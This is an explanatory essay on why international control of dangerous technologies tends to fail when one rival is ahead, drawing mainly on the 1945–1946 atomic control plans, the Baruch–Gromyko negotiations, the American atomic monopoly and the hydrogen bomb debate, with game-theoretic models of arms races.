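# Why international control of dangerous technologies fails when one rival is ahead

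## What international control is and what a lead changes

International control means placing a dangerous technology under rules or an authority that binds every state able to build it. The phrase dates from the first years of the atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of that period, defines it as effective international regulation of atomic weapons and the science and technology behind them, through either agreements among many states or an international organisation. Early supporters of international control did not want a simple ban, because they expected atomic energy to bring benefits as well as bombs. The best-known scheme was the Baruch Plan, which the United States, then the only state with the bomb, put to the United Nations in June 1946. Negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

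Governments, scientists and campaigners have since proposed many other ways to control a dangerous technology or halt a race over it, most recently for artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026. Often one state was already ahead when the proposal was made. A common explanation for the failures is that the leading state will not give up its advantage and the state behind will not give up its chance to catch up. Testing that explanation requires defining some terms, especially "ahead".

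### The basic terms

Arms control is narrower than international control and consists of agreed limits on weapons between states that remain possible enemies. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), a lexicon from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes it from disarmament, which reduces or abolishes weapons that states already have. An arms control agreement need not make any state's arsenal smaller. It may cap the number of weapons, prohibit certain types, restrict exports or require the parties to tell each other where their forces are.

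The modern idea of arms control took shape around 1960. Until then, most Americans who thought about disarmament saw it as an alternative to military policy. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that the two belonged together, and that the essence of arms control was "reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies" in military matters. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that this claim was bolder than it now sounds, because although even hardened cold warriors accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate about some things, Schelling and Halperin saw a common interest in military policy itself, where the conflict seemed sharpest. They reasoned that both sides can lose a war, even if perhaps only one can win it, since some other outcome would have left each better off than fighting.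 Schelling made the same point in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), writing that in military preparations, and even in war, one side's gain is not always the other's loss. Enemies could therefore cooperate to make war less likely, to limit it if it came, or to cut the cost and risk of preparing for it.

Governments also negotiate controls for less cooperative reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a historical essay, distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability (limits on weapons that reward striking first) and advantage (terms that restrict the rival more than oneself). Negotiators have often pursued more than one of these in a single treaty. Seeking advantage can also be defended as a way to keep the peace, on the argument that some states are more prone to war than others and the peaceful ones should stay stronger. A state may therefore seek an agreement to gain a lead, even though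 a lead can also be an obstacle to agreement.

A freeze is an agreement by all sides to keep their current capabilities but stop adding to them. The fullest version came from Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher whose 1980 memorandum started a national campaign. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, she proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop making nuclear material for weapons, stop testing and assembling warheads, and stop testing, producing and deploying the missiles and new aircraft that carry them. Each side could still repair its existing weapons or replace them with the same type. A more recent proposal, the Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025), asks the nuclear-armed states for a "mutual and verifiable halt" to deployment and development. A halt by only one side is called a unilateral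 halt and raises different problems.

Verification is how each side checks that the other complies. UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024) divides it into monitoring what the parties do, analysing the results, and judging whether a party has kept its obligations. That judgment is partly political, however good the data. A state can monitor with its own satellites and other intelligence, or with the other side's cooperation through data exchanges and on-site inspections. The United Nations has accepted since 1978 that no verification system will be perfect. The standard is whether the system detects a violation early enough for the other parties to act.

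### Four kinds of lead

A lead in weapons held can be measured by counting them. In the early 1980s, critics of the nuclear freeze pointed out that the Soviet Union had some 600 intermediate-range missiles that could strike America's allies and that the United States had no comparable missiles.

A lead in capability means having technology that can do more than a rival's. In the same years, for example, the United States had a substantial lead in small, accurate, long-range cruise missiles, which were then new.

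Capacity to build is how fast a state could add to what it has. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) estimates that, without mutual limits, the United States and Russia could field hundreds more nuclear weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The size of a force today is therefore a poor guide to its size in the near future, and a state that can expand faster than its rival has a lead even if their forces are now the same size.

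A lead in time is how long the follower takes to reach the point the leader has already reached. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, a lead of about four years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race* lists later American firsts, including thermonuclear weapons, nuclear submarines and solid-fuel missiles. It also notes that both superpowers kept seeking an advantage while saying they accepted parity (rough equality in the forces concerned).

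These leads need not belong to the same state. The freeze debate of the early 1980s was largely an argument about which of them to count. The Soviet Union had more strategic missiles, including more and larger land-based ones. The United States had many more intercontinental bombers, and more warheads in total because its submarines and bombers carried so many. Supporters of the freeze considered all of these together and judged the two sides equal. The Reagan administration looked chiefly at land-based missiles and the pace of Soviet modernisation, and concluded that the United States was dangerously behind.

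Which leads an agreement affects depends on its terms. A halt to deployment alone fixes the number of weapons in service but does not limit production, so either side could stockpile weapons and deploy them quickly if the agreement collapsed. Forsberg's freeze covered production for this reason. It did not cover conventional air defences or anti-submarine weapons, and critics objected that Soviet progress in those fields would slowly make America's frozen bombers and submarines easier to destroy. If research continues under a halt to deployment, the follower can also narrow a lead in time by catching up in knowledge while weapon counts stay the same. Unsurprisingly, states usually prefer to limit the arms in which others have the advantage, as Tulliu and Schmalberger note.

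### Why equal rivals gain from restraint and still arm

It helps to begin with two rivals of equal strength. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation around 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about two prisoners to make the game accessible to an audience of psychologists. *Conflict*, a textbook chapter on game theory in politics, applies it to the American–Soviet arms race of the 1960s to 1980s. Each side chooses whether to arm or to hold back without knowing what the other will choose, and each ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

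- 4: superiority, because only the other side holds back
- 3: mutual restraint, which gives parity without the expense of a race
- 2: an arms race, which gives parity at great expense
- 1: inferiority, because only the other side arms

In the table, the first number in each cell is A's ranking and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

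Both sides prefer mutual restraint to the race because they end up level either way and restraint costs less. But if B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. Arming is therefore better for A whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same holds for B, so both arm and get 2 each, when they could have had 3. This result is stable because a side that stopped alone would fall from 2 to 1.

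The model leaves out many factors, including the political influence of arms manufacturers. Its numbers only rank the outcomes, so a result ranked 4 is not twice as good as one ranked 2, and the table does not show how strongly either side prefers one outcome to another.

Each side in the prisoner's dilemma would like to come out on top, but rivals can end up in a race even without that wish. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, attributed this to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid Germany's coast and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, British ministers saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis judged that they were half right but overlooked the threat their own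 ships posed to Germany.

If both sides prefer mutual restraint to superiority, 4 and 3 change places in the table and arming is no longer dominant. Each side now does best to hold back if its rival holds back, but still does best to arm if its rival arms. A may doubt B for many reasons, such as the chance that B will misread the situation or that new leaders with other aims will take over. If either side has enough doubt, it will arm, which leads to the race that neither wanted.

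Verification helps in both versions. If each side can detect cheating and answer it quickly, neither can count on an outcome where only one side cheats. The practical choice is then between mutual cooperation, worth 3 or 4 depending on the version, and mutual defection, worth 2. Jervis observes that each state would then give up its power to defect if the others lost theirs too. This basic case for international control so far assumes that the rivals are equals.

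### What inequality changes

The table assumes that an arms race ends level, so both sides rank it the same. But for a leader that expects to stay ahead, the race leads to something nearer superiority, while a treaty with equal limits leads to parity. The leader may therefore rank the race 3 and mutual restraint 2. The follower still prefers restraint, but no cell in the table is now better than the race for both states. This removes the dilemma and the shared gain that made a bargain possible.

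The follower's ranking can change as well. A follower that expects to catch up may prefer to keep racing, because a freeze at today's levels would keep it behind.

A deal has to give each side more than it expects to get without one, which is its no-deal outcome. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds this condition into a formal model of arming and monitoring. Equal rivals have similar no-deal outcomes, so equal terms are worth about the same to each. When one rival is ahead, identical obligations can benefit one side and hurt the other. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) notes that both sides gain by avoiding the costs of competition, but each also wants the agreement to leave it in the strongest possible position. The wider the gap between them, the harder it is to find terms that both consider fair, since equal ceilings take more from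 the leader and a freeze prevents the follower from catching up.

A country can lead in several ways, so almost any freeze preserves someone's advantage in something. The Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for a partial freeze in 1964, saying the terms would lock it into strategic inferiority. President Reagan rejected an immediate freeze in 1982 for the same reason, saying the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority".

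Inequality also affects how much a state risks by trusting its rival, and this can favour restraint. Jervis argues that a state that could survive being cheated can safely wait to see what its rival does. Some American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb reasoned this way around 1950. They thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough that even a Soviet lead in the new weapon would not endanger it, while the programme's advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union built the bomb first. A lead can therefore make restraint safer for the leader, but it does little for the follower, which has no such margin. Jervis adds that a state whose safety depends on being stronger than others gives them reason to arm.

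Coe and Vaynman reject the strongest version of the claim that control plans fail when one rival is ahead, which is that a leader has nothing to gain from limits. They argue that even a government that believes in superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost, so an agreement that preserved its lead at lower cost ought to appeal to it. They think the main obstacle is that inspections reveal too much. If they are right, a lead narrows the range of acceptable terms but doesn't always rule out an agreement.

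A list of failed plans among unequal rivals does not show that the inequality caused the failures. Arms control is rare in general, and states devoted about 2.2 per cent of world output to their militaries in 2016, largely free of agreed limits. Plans among unequal rivals would therefore often have failed even if the inequality had made no difference. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of 1946 overdetermined, with mistrust and Soviet resistance to inspection contributing alongside the American monopoly. Unequal rivals have also signed agreements. Between the world wars, Japan accepted six units of naval strength for every ten allowed to the United States and to Britain, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let some states keep nuclear weapons while others promised never to acquire them. Because a lead was present in both the failures and the successes, its presence alone cannot explain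 which plans failed.

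## The atomic control plans of 1945 and 1946: who gives up what first

The first proposals for international control of the atomic bomb did not set out who should give up what, or when. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on international control. In a memorandum for Roosevelt that July, which Zaidi and Dafoe summarise, Bohr warned of an arms race and called for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. He did not explain how states would check on each other or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt had mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

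Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior officials in American wartime science, put a more cautious proposal to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, in September 1944. They expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted to share scientific knowledge with all countries, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections. If they were right about the lead, the United States had a reason to bargain while it was still ahead.

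Stimson at first hoped to trade atomic information for a more liberal Soviet government. By September 1945 he had given that up and proposed a simple agreement in which the Soviet Union would not develop the bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. He offered no way to check or enforce the agreement, and some who heard him at a crucial meeting thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

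Bush produced the first plan with a definite order in November 1945. It had three stages:

1. A United Nations agency would spread scientific information, and scientists would have free access to basic research in other countries.
2. A United Nations inspection system would begin work while states gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical knowledge.
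3. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

Under this order the United States would disarm only after other countries had opened their mines and plants. Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a modified version, which his officials Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky loosened so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes then left key passages on the stages out of the proposal he took to a Moscow conference in December, and had to restore them when President Truman objected.

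The Soviet Union accepted the principle of stages at that conference. Wu (1972) reports in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that it did so mainly in exchange for a close link between the planned atomic commission and the Security Council, where it had a veto. The General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 and told it to work by "separate stages", each of which would build the confidence needed for the next. The two governments had not agreed on what any stage would contain.

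### The Acheson–Lilienthal design

Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to prepare the American position. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The leading physicist among them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The report describes how the consultants began by trying to design an inspection system and concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security.

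Part of the difficulty was technical, because building a reactor and building a bomb involve many of the same steps. If countries ran their own plants and merely promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to judge what each plant was for. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant (a factory that separates the kind of uranium used in bombs), who would have to check individual workers as well as accounts and instruments. An agency that only policed others would also fall behind the science, and its inspectors could not search for a type of factory they did not know existed. The consultants doubted that good scientists would accept such dreary work.

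The Acheson-Lilienthal report gave even more weight to the political problems of inspection. Large numbers of foreigners would be questioning citizens and looking into industrial secrets, and every inspection would challenge the host country's good faith. Countries that suspected each other would have a motive to start secret programmes of their own.

The consultants proposed changing what states could lawfully do. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant able to make bomb material in quantity. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, partly so that no government could get ahead of it in the science. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be a violation, whatever the owner intended. Barnard and colleagues thought it far easier to discover an operation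 that should not exist than to prove that someone was misusing a lawful one.

States and private firms could still do anything the consultants considered safe. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, later, generate power, under licence from the Authority and with fuel leased from it. Inspection would shrink to a worldwide search for ore and visits to licensed reactors, often by engineers who also gave technical advice. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might ask an international court for access.

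Much of this depended on denaturing, which meant mixing bomb material with another form of the same element to spoil it for weapons but not for reactors. The consultants admitted that a determined country could reverse the process, and estimated that it would need two or three years to turn the fuel of one power reactor into a few bombs. Others soon questioned the idea, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, called scientists together to assess how much safety denaturing offered, according to a press release in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe note that the technique did not work as the consultants had hoped. Without it, power reactors under national control are dangerous too, so the Authority would have had to run them itself or rely on the heavy inspection it was meant to avoid.

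The consultants also planned for the collapse of international control. They accepted that the Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it and that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They therefore wanted the Authority's charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could seize the plants on theirs, and no side would be far ahead. Putting plants in other countries would end the American lead in capacity to build bombs.

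### A balance only at the end

The balance would not exist until the plan was nearly complete. Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that during the transition the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The bomb plants would still be in the United States, and nobody else would have practical experience of running them.

The order of disclosure protected the American lead. During the talks, the United States would release only the theory other delegations needed to understand its proposals. Acheson's committee estimated that this theory might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. The United States would share most of the remaining scientific knowledge when the proposed international Authority came into being, industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and the design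 of the bomb last. Physical control would pass to the Authority in a similar order, from raw materials to production plants to explosives. The committee's covering letter left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

Wu's account of the drafting shows that the consultants had not wanted to write about this transition. In their first version, they wrote only that the process would have to begin with a survey of raw materials, and Acheson's committee insisted on more. Bush, a committee member, argued that giving up the monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets stronger, because the United States had sent most of its troops home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Acheson saw the early stages as a test, and the process would stop there if other countries had shown bad faith. Groves wanted the stages spelled out as explicitly as possible,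 so that Americans could see what position they would be in if someone betrayed them.

The consultants feared that a section on stages would imply distrust and make the plan look like an American scheme, but they included one because they expected someone else to write it if they refused. They wrote that the order and timing of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked once in operation. They left most of the schedule to negotiators.

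This let them finish the report, but it set aside the problem that the two governments would have to solve first. A country has little reason to join a system that will be safe for everyone once complete if joining leaves it exposed during the transition. The consultants nearly said this themselves when they acknowledged that countries that feared the United States could feel safer only as the Authority placed dangerous plants inside their borders. Their own schedule put that step near the end.

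### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing after Baruch pledged in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards. Baruch refused to act as a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and they declined to keep working under him.

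*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), a speech given on 14 June 1946, kept the Authority, its control of dangerous activities and the wide distribution of plants. It gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. It also made explicit that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its full know-how only when a control system was operating effectively and punishments for violators were in place.

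Baruch's largest additions concerned punishment. He wanted fixed penalties, as immediate and certain as possible, for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing an Authority plant or obstructing the Authority's work. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty. He demanded that no veto protect a country that broke this particular agreement.

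He argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants to create the consultants' strategic balance would make the rivals more equal, but it would also bring each of them closer to a bomb.

Baruch asked for complete information on world supplies of uranium and thorium, including American ones, although Zaidi and Dafoe describe his plan as beginning with a survey of Soviet resources. The consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job. The survey was still likely to disadvantage the Soviet Union more, because its ore was one of the few things it could hide, whereas the American advantage rested on bombs, plants and experience.

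Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order five days later. The press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* described a treaty under which states would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and within six months enact severe penalties for violations. Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) was only three pages long. He proposed two committees, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to work out how to ensure compliance, and he insisted on keeping the veto. Wu cites a historian's judgment that this was "no plan at all", because Gromyko was deliberately vague about control.

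He explained a little more at a closed meeting in July. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported him as saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. But with the veto in place, either the United States or the Soviet Union could have blocked sanctions against itself.

Neither government published a complete timetable. The American column below follows Baruch's speech and, for points he did not address, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The entries on what each side would hold are inferences from the proposed terms.

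| Stage | American plan | If it stops there | Soviet plan | If it stops there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | The US discloses some theory. Nobody admits inspectors or disarms. | The US keeps its bombs, plants and know-how. The USSR gains some theory and keeps its secrets. | A committee organises the exchange of scientific information. Nobody admits inspectors or disarms. | The US keeps its monopoly. The USSR keeps its secrets. |
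| Treaty takes effect | All states open their ore deposits to the Authority's survey and share scientific knowledge. The US may still make bombs. | The US keeps its bombs and plants and knows more about Soviet ore. The USSR has lost some secrecy. | All states ban atomic weapons. The US destroys its bombs within three months. Inspection is still unsettled. | The US has no bombs but keeps its plants and know-how. Nobody has checked whether the USSR is building a bomb. |
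| Control expands | The Authority takes over mines and dangerous plants and builds new plants abroad. States share industrial know-how. The US may still hold bombs. | The US is still ahead. The USSR has opened its mines and plants, and may have an Authority plant on its soil. | States pass penalties into law within six months. A committee works on ways to ensure compliance. | The US can rebuild its bombs. The USSR can continue any secret programme. |
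| Full operation | The US stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and gives the Authority its bomb know-how. | No state has bombs. Each can seize the plants on its soil, so nobody is far ahead. | The Security Council oversees compliance, subject to the veto. | No state has declared bombs. Each keeps its own plants, and the US has the most experience. |

Each side's plan required the other to make the first major concession. The Soviet Union would have had to give up secrecy while the United States still had bombs under the American plan, while the Soviet plan required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone had settled how to inspect the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe call the early American advantage a hidden veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little.

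### Wallace's two cards

The best-known American critic of this sequence was Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce. He attacked the plan in a letter to the president in July 1946, which became public in September. Moscow's only two cards in the negotiations, he argued, were American ignorance of its scientific and technical progress and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. The United States held a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. In his view, Washington was asking Moscow to show both cards immediately, after which the Americans would decide whether to continue negotiating.

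Wallace overstated the case in one respect. Baruch offered to fix the later stages in the Authority's charter, so a treaty would have obliged the United States to continue. The United States would also have disclosed some theory before the treaty existed. But the obligation to disarm depended on control becoming "fully effective", and the plan did not settle who would decide when it was. Acheson himself saw the early stages as a test that other countries might fail, which was close to what Wallace described.

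Wallace also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, as did Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they thought necessary, even by going to war, and no Security Council vote could stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had little strategic value. In their account, Baruch stressed the issue so heavily in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

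The veto probably mattered more to Moscow than this argument implies. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in practice. Without a veto, a majority friendly to Washington could have declared the Soviet Union in violation while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs. The veto could not have prevented an American attack, but it could have stopped the United Nations from authorizing one. The dispute over punishment was therefore partly about when the United States would disarm, since it would have been less able to enforce a penalty if it had disarmed at the start.

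### The vote and what followed

Gromyko told the Commission in July that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates then turned to technical questions. In October a scientific committee found no basis in the available facts for thinking that effective control was technically impossible. The Soviet member called the committee's conclusions hypothetical because most of the information came from the United States, which had released only part of what it knew.

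Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, attacked Baruch and his plan at the General Assembly that autumn and called for general arms reductions. In a November cable to Stalin, summarised in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, he suggested adding a body for international control, created through the Security Council. The two sides were a little closer on the principle of inspection than in June, but the Soviet Union still insisted on the Council's authority.

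The Commission voted on 30 December 1946, according to a chronology in a document archive run by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. Ten members approved a report based largely on the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it despite the vote. Baruch and his staff resigned soon afterwards. The Council returned the question to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the talks ended in November 1949.

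By then few participants had much hope of agreement, and some may never have wanted one. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that from mid-1946 the American administration kept negotiating only for propaganda. Baruch's team wanted the public to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed, and preferred no deal to a weaker one. Historians think Moscow never expected the United States to accept Gromyko's proposal and hoped to embarrass the Americans while learning more about their programme. A more guarded judgment, in the Maryland archive, is that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or desirable.

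This evidence is stronger for the later negotiations than for the design of the plans. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants believed in their scheme, and Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to put a proposal forward. Motives are also hard to infer from the terms alone, since a government that wanted an agreement but feared betrayal might have proposed the same self-protective stages as one that wanted its rival to refuse. Whatever the motive, the negotiators never tested a sequence that both sides might have considered fair.

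### Could a fairer order have worked?

The American sequence could have been fairer. The United States could have stopped making bombs when the survey of raw materials began, a step the Acheson–Lilienthal Report did not rule out. This would have answered *Pravda*, which asked in the first detailed Soviet attack on the plan why America should go on making bombs through most of the transition. The stages could also have overlapped, as Cohen and Pasvolsky had proposed, or the Authority could have built some of its first new plants in the Soviet Union.

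These changes would have narrowed the gap, but the exchange would still have favored the United States. It could have resumed making bombs soon after a breakdown, while the Soviet Union could not have made its mines and laboratories secret again once foreigners knew where they were. Inspection might even have guided an American attack on them. Building plants on Soviet soil early would have benefited Moscow more than a halt in American bomb-making, but it would also have passed on know-how that the United States could not take back, and Baruch had promised the Senate that nothing would be disclosed without safeguards.

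Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault. The United States would have disarmed without any means of finding out whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Destroying the American bombs would have been a smaller loss than most people assumed, because the United States had only about seven in January 1946 and its plants and trained staff could have made more.

Bush's point about the Soviet armies raised a problem with the outcome of the process as well as its order. Even if every atomic stage had gone perfectly, the United States would have lost the weapon it relied on and the Soviet Union would have kept its larger army. A fair bargain might have had to include conventional forces. Baruch had wanted the plan to cover general disarmament, and leaving it out let the Soviet Union take up the idea as its own.

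There is also good evidence that Moscow objected to more than the order of steps. If that had been the only obstacle, it could have accepted the Authority and asked the United States to disarm sooner, but it also opposed international ownership of plants. Wu reports that in the later talks the Soviet Union would accept periodic inspections of declared facilities but not permanent inspectors, and that most of the Commission thought its proposals did almost nothing about hidden facilities. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country.

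This supports Zaidi and Dafoe's view that the failure had several causes, and that removing any one of them would probably not have produced an agreement. Besides the problem of who would give up what first and the risks of inspection, they point to weak support in both governments, confused policymaking in Washington, the discovery of Soviet atomic spies, and disputes over eastern Europe and Iran. They doubt that better-informed or more orderly policymaking would have saved the plan.

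That judgment is persuasive, but the causes were not independent. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the structural obstacles contributed to the confusion and the lack of support. The American lead made it easier for officials in Washington to do without a deal, and it made inspection more dangerous for a country that could not retaliate with atomic weapons. Some of the causes they list may therefore be partly effects of that lead, although the quarrels over Europe would have existed without it.

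They suggest five ways in which history would have had to differ for international control to have had a chance:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945 and his successors are more accommodating.
- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They have parity in both conventional and nuclear power.
- Their leaders worry far more about a long-term arms race.
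- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or coercion.

Of these, parity comes closest to a test of whether the lead itself was decisive. The first would have ended much of the rivalry, and the last would have been control imposed by the leader. Zaidi and Dafoe specify parity in both bombs and troops because in 1946 the United States was ahead in bombs and the Soviet Union was ahead in troops on the ground in Europe. With rough equality in both, the two countries could have opened similar plants to inspection and given up similar weapons at each stage, though Stalin would still have had to admit the inspectors. A breakdown would have left the two countries about level.

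## Why the side that is ahead keeps its lead

The American plan of 1946 let the United States keep its bombs until almost the last step. Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe consider the episode rare, because influential people in a state with a monopoly seriously thought about giving it up. Leaders have more often tried to stay ahead. Their case for doing so is unilateral-advantage reasoning, the argument that a state is safer using or extending its own advantage than accepting limits that bind both sides. Officials seldom state the whole argument at once, but it has five premises:

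1. The state has a large lead over its rival.
2. The lead will last long enough to be useful.
3. The state can turn the lead into safety or political influence.
4. The state can extend the lead with further effort.
5. The rival would not match any restraint.

A government that believes it is far ahead and can stay there expects to do well without a deal. If it also believes the rival would cheat, it expects to gain little from a deal.

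A government that is sure its rival will arm even if the government holds back has less reason to count on a long lead, because such a rival will probably catch up. Distrust of the rival is also a stronger argument against a unilateral halt than against a mutual ban, at least if the leader could detect a violation and recover in time.

A state may also race defensively if coming second would be a disaster, even when it expects its rival to catch up soon afterwards.

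### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

American officials relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet armies in Europe, and some also expected it to help in negotiations. In September 1945, Byrnes went to a foreign ministers' conference in London hoping the bomb would make the Soviet delegation easier to deal with. Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded nothing, and the conference broke up without agreement. Stimson warned Truman that same month that Soviet distrust would grow if the United States negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

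The American atomic monopoly did not prevent Soviet pressure. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the weapons physicist Herbert York recalls the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948. The Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin the same year. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but the ones it sent could not carry atomic bombs. Moscow lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had kept the city supplied for almost a year.

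The best defence of the American atomic monopoly is that it may have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe. Churchill said in March 1949 that only the American bomb had prevented one. His claim fits the argument in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that peaceful states should stay stronger. The Soviet Union had the larger army and never attacked, but it had just lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and the peace in Europe continued after it had atomic bombs of its own. The monopoly probably made Soviet leaders more cautious about a major war, but there is little sign that it won concessions from them.

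### Proposals to force an agreement

If the lead was going to be short, one option was to use it quickly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the Western powers should invite the Soviet Union to join an international authority and threaten war if it refused. He thought Moscow would probably give in. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a realistic United States would let only firm allies have atomic weapons, and would destroy the plants of any other country that began making them. In October 1948 Churchill, then in opposition, urged the West to press for a settlement before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

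Baruch's plan had left Moscow free to refuse and build its own bomb. Russell wanted to replace that no-deal outcome with a war.

The American government never adopted such a policy, partly because the bomb was less powerful as a threat than it seemed. The United States still had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the attack would not by itself bring surrender or stop Soviet forces from advancing into western Europe. America's allies would therefore have suffered much of the harm if the threat had failed. Even if the threat had worked, foreign inspectors would have needed access to the whole Soviet Union for years, and the United States would have had to keep renewing the threat.

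Many Americans also thought it wrong to start a war. NSC-68, the government's main statement of Cold War strategy, rejected preventive war on moral and military grounds in April 1950. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The American stockpile became large enough to support a serious threat only as the monopoly was ending.

### The hydrogen bomb

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which he called "the way to stay ahead". Such a bomb uses an atomic explosion to ignite a form of hydrogen. Adding more of this cheap fuel makes the explosion bigger, limited only by what an aircraft or ship can carry.

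In late October, the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, considered the proposal to develop the hydrogen bomb. The eight members present estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none supported an all-out effort.

Six members wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to never building the hydrogen bomb, which they called a possible weapon of genocide. They did not think it certain that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, and they argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one. If the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, they wrote, retaliating with America's large stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective as retaliating with hydrogen bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

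In the same report, the committee asked for studies of new plants to make more bomb material and recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was not asking the United States to give up its lead in atomic weapons. The members thought the United States could do without the hydrogen bomb because it was so far ahead in atomic weapons.

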